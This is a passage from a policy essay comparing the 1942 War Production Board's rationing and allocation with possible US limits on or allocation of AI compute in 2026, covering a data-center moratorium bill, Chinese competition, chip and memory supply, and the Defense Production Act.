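
An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is closer to a limitation order. Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and it would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Construction sites are easy to see and inspect. But owners could keep putting newer chips into existing buildings, so compute would keep growing for a while, and developers could build elsewhere.

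Foreign competition is the main objection to any American limit. The Board's ban on cars did not help Germany make more of them, but a pause in the United States might let Chinese developers catch up. Supporters of a pause can reply that China is well behind in compute. Epoch AI puts the capacity of a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. With that lead, the United States would lose less ground in a short pause than opponents fear, but a long one could still let China catch up. The bill tries to deal with this problem, which the Board never faced, by calling for international agreements.

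Compute is easy to allocate because it has few suppliers, and that would also make a limit easier to enforce. A regulator could refuse chips to a company that broke the rules, as the Board withheld materials from violators. Neither allocating chips nor refusing them would be much use against a developer that already had enough.

### 1942 and 2026

The wartime program also depended on conditions that the AI industry mostly lacks.

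| | 1942 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Millions unemployed, and car plants free once the Board banned cars | Memory makers sold out and TSMC's capacity tight |
| Legal setting | Declared war and new powers from Congress | No general mobilization, and most powers due to expire on 11 December |
| Product | Weapons the services had specified | Chips that change every year or two and models that change within months |
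| Main buyer | The government, for itself and its allies | Private cloud and AI companies |
| What is hardest to replace | Machine tools, metals and, later, labor | Advanced plants, memory and expert staff |

Early war orders could put idle people and machines to work because there was so much unused capacity in 1940. An order for AI chips now would mostly wait behind existing orders. That is a good reason not to expect a quick rise in output, but a weaker argument against allocation, because the Board's clearest achievement was to redirect a nearly fixed supply of metal. The supply of AI chips is arguably in a similar position now.

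The Board took steel from cars and refrigerators, but nearly all high-bandwidth memory already goes into AI chips, so a compute plan would mostly move chips from one AI user to another. This might still be worthwhile if the military or public researchers could not get the chips they needed, but the country would give up useful AI services as well as convenience.

Americans accepted the losses in 1942 because the country was at war. Congress gave Roosevelt the powers and money he needed, and few people thought they had a right to a new car. In 2026, even during the war with Iran, Congress last renewed the Defense Production Act for only ten weeks. The Act does not require a declared war, though, and Roosevelt's officials issued priority ratings and cut car production before Pearl Harbor. Their experience in 1941 suggests that a president could do the same today, but that companies would resist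 and officials would settle for modest cuts until the danger was obvious.

In 1942 the Board only partly knew what it had to produce, because the military services kept changing their requirements and designs. But a tank built in 1943 was still useful in 1945. If a committee chose an AI model to mass-produce, a better one would probably be on sale before production finished. The committee should leave the choice of models to developers and could allot compute instead, as the wartime Requirements Committee allotted aluminum without deciding how to build a plane.

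The Board's tools would work poorly on AI models. A trained model is a file of weights that its owner can copy at almost no cost, so there is nothing to ration except the compute needed to run it. The Board could requisition an idle lathe and send it to another factory, where any skilled machinist could use it. The government might be able to run a seized copy of a model, but the copy would fall behind unless people who knew how to improve it kept working on it. Researchers can resign, and the Board had no power even to assign gold miners to copper mines.

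One reply is that the government would not need to take the staff. The government hired Chrysler for its engineers and managers, who stayed at Chrysler, and it could hire an AI company the same way. That arrangement depends on the company's consent, which the Defense Department could not get from Anthropic on the terms it wanted. It also works less well if the government wants to be sure the company will still have its best people a year later.

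The US government is a small customer in this market. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data center revenue, 110 percent more than a year earlier. According to secwatch.observer's summary, $60.1 billion of it came from the largest cloud and internet companies, and the rest came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. The Defense Department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. In 1944, by contrast, more than half of the carbon steel and most of the aluminum went to military uses.

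With private demand on this scale, the government does not have to persuade companies to invest, as it had to in 1940. The demand also makes priority ratings safer to use. A rated order for a few thousand chips would briefly delay some commercial customers without starting the priority inflation that overwhelmed the Board's early system. For most defense needs, a rating or paying the market price would probably be enough. Allocation would make more sense if the government wanted a share so large that its own orders crowded one another out, or if it wanted to protect buyers such as universities that cloud companies could easily outbid.
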